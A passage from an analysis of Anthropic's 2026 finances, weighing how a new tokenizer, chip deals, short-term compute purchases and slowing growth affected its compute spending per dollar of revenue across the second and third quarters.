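That demand would lower the ratio by spreading training costs over more revenue. It would also keep rented chips in use at hours when they might otherwise have been idle, and a company that reserves capacity in advance usually pays for it whether or not customers use it. In both ways, the shortage that annoyed customers probably helped lower the ratio.

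The tokenizer's effect on revenue was small compared with Anthropic's overall growth. Revenue rose by $6.8 billion from the first quarter to the second, and the tokenizer's effect in the main case, $0.84 billion, is about an eighth of that. By September, Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, so existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. A tokenizer that makes the same text cost a third more can't account for much of that increase.

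Cheaper chips are a weaker explanation for the timing. The Decoder pointed to Anthropic's deals with Google and Amazon, which may well explain why its costs are lower than they would be with other suppliers. But those chips would explain a fall of 23 cents in one quarter only if they had become much cheaper or Anthropic had moved a lot of its work onto them. Much of the capacity in its newer contracts hadn't arrived yet. Deliveries under one $63 billion lease of Broadcom chips, for example, don't start until 2027.

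Quartz (2026) described the projected fall as a measure of Anthropic's improving efficiency. Anthropic may have learned to serve more tokens from each chip, and Sacra lists more efficient models, caching and better use of capacity as ways to reduce costs. Anthropic would have had room to improve, since The Information reported in January, according to Zitron, that running its models cost 23% more than the company had expected. But the ratio alone can't distinguish better engineering from growth, because either would have lowered it.

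### The rise in the third quarter

Anthropic's compute spending rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue in the third quarter, according to the amended filing cited in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). Revenue grew by 47% and compute spending by 78%, so each additional dollar of revenue came with about 80 cents of additional compute spending.

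Anthropic attributed the lower margin mainly to $5.0 billion of computing bought under short-term commitments, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its long-term contracts. TechCrunch linked these purchases to smaller cloud providers, such as Britain's Nscale. They might also include the SpaceX capacity, given its 90-day notice period. The full fee for that capacity would be $3.75 billion for the quarter.

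Lower prices also explain about 2 of the 10 cents. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the two quarters. Adding that back brings the ratio down to 56 cents. To explain the other 8 cents, the short-term computing would have to cost about 40% more than long-term capacity, which seems possible for chips rented at short notice during a shortage.

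The ratio rose in the third quarter, even though the tokenizer applied throughout the quarter and to more models than before. If the tokenizer had been the main reason for the low ratio in the second quarter, the ratio should have stayed low or fallen further, unless something else outweighed it. The rise suggests that the tokenizer's effect was small compared with what Anthropic pays for chips, but it doesn't rule out an effect, because costlier computing could clearly have outweighed one.

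Anthropic also made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. The second quarter was its only profitable one in the last seven, according to MarketWatch. The loss is a poor measure of the cost of serving Claude because it includes non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) put those charges at $2.0 billion. Without them, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, fairly close to the profit of more than $1 billion that Brookhart and colleagues forecast in July.

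Slower growth made the extra computing harder to absorb. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blamed the slowdown partly on customers' dislike of Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and partly on stronger competition from OpenAI. If the higher effective price contributed to that dislike, the tokenizer may have cost Anthropic some revenue by the third quarter. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, wrote that demand for Claude Code and other products might be nearing saturation.

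From now on, revenue growth will probably affect the ratio far more than the tokenizer does. Anthropic has committed to spending $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September, nearly all of it on computing. Four quarters of revenue at the third quarter's level would total only $67.8 billion. Payments and accounting expenses don't always fall in the same period, but without further growth the ratio could easily go back above 72 cents.

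### What Anthropic would need to publish

Company-wide accounts can't isolate the tokenizer's effect. Isolating it would require weekly revenue, token counts and serving costs for each model from March to June 2026, with training costs kept separate. Weekly figures would also show what had changed by the time SpaceX's capacity arrived in May.

The most useful comparison would be of the revenue and serving cost for a million characters of similar text on Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If Anthropic earned $10 from that text on Opus 4.6 and spent $4 serving it, and the new tokenizer raised both by 30%, revenue would be $13 and the cost $5.20. Anthropic would still spend 40 cents per dollar of revenue, but it would keep $7.80 instead of $6. If the cost rose only to $4.50, Anthropic would spend about 35 cents per dollar.

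Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November ahead of a Nasdaq listing (Anthropic, 2026), so it will have to publish quarterly accounts. Such accounts rarely break down costs by product in this much detail. But Anthropic has already estimated how much revenue it lost through price reductions, and it could presumably estimate how much it gained from the tokenizer in a similar way.
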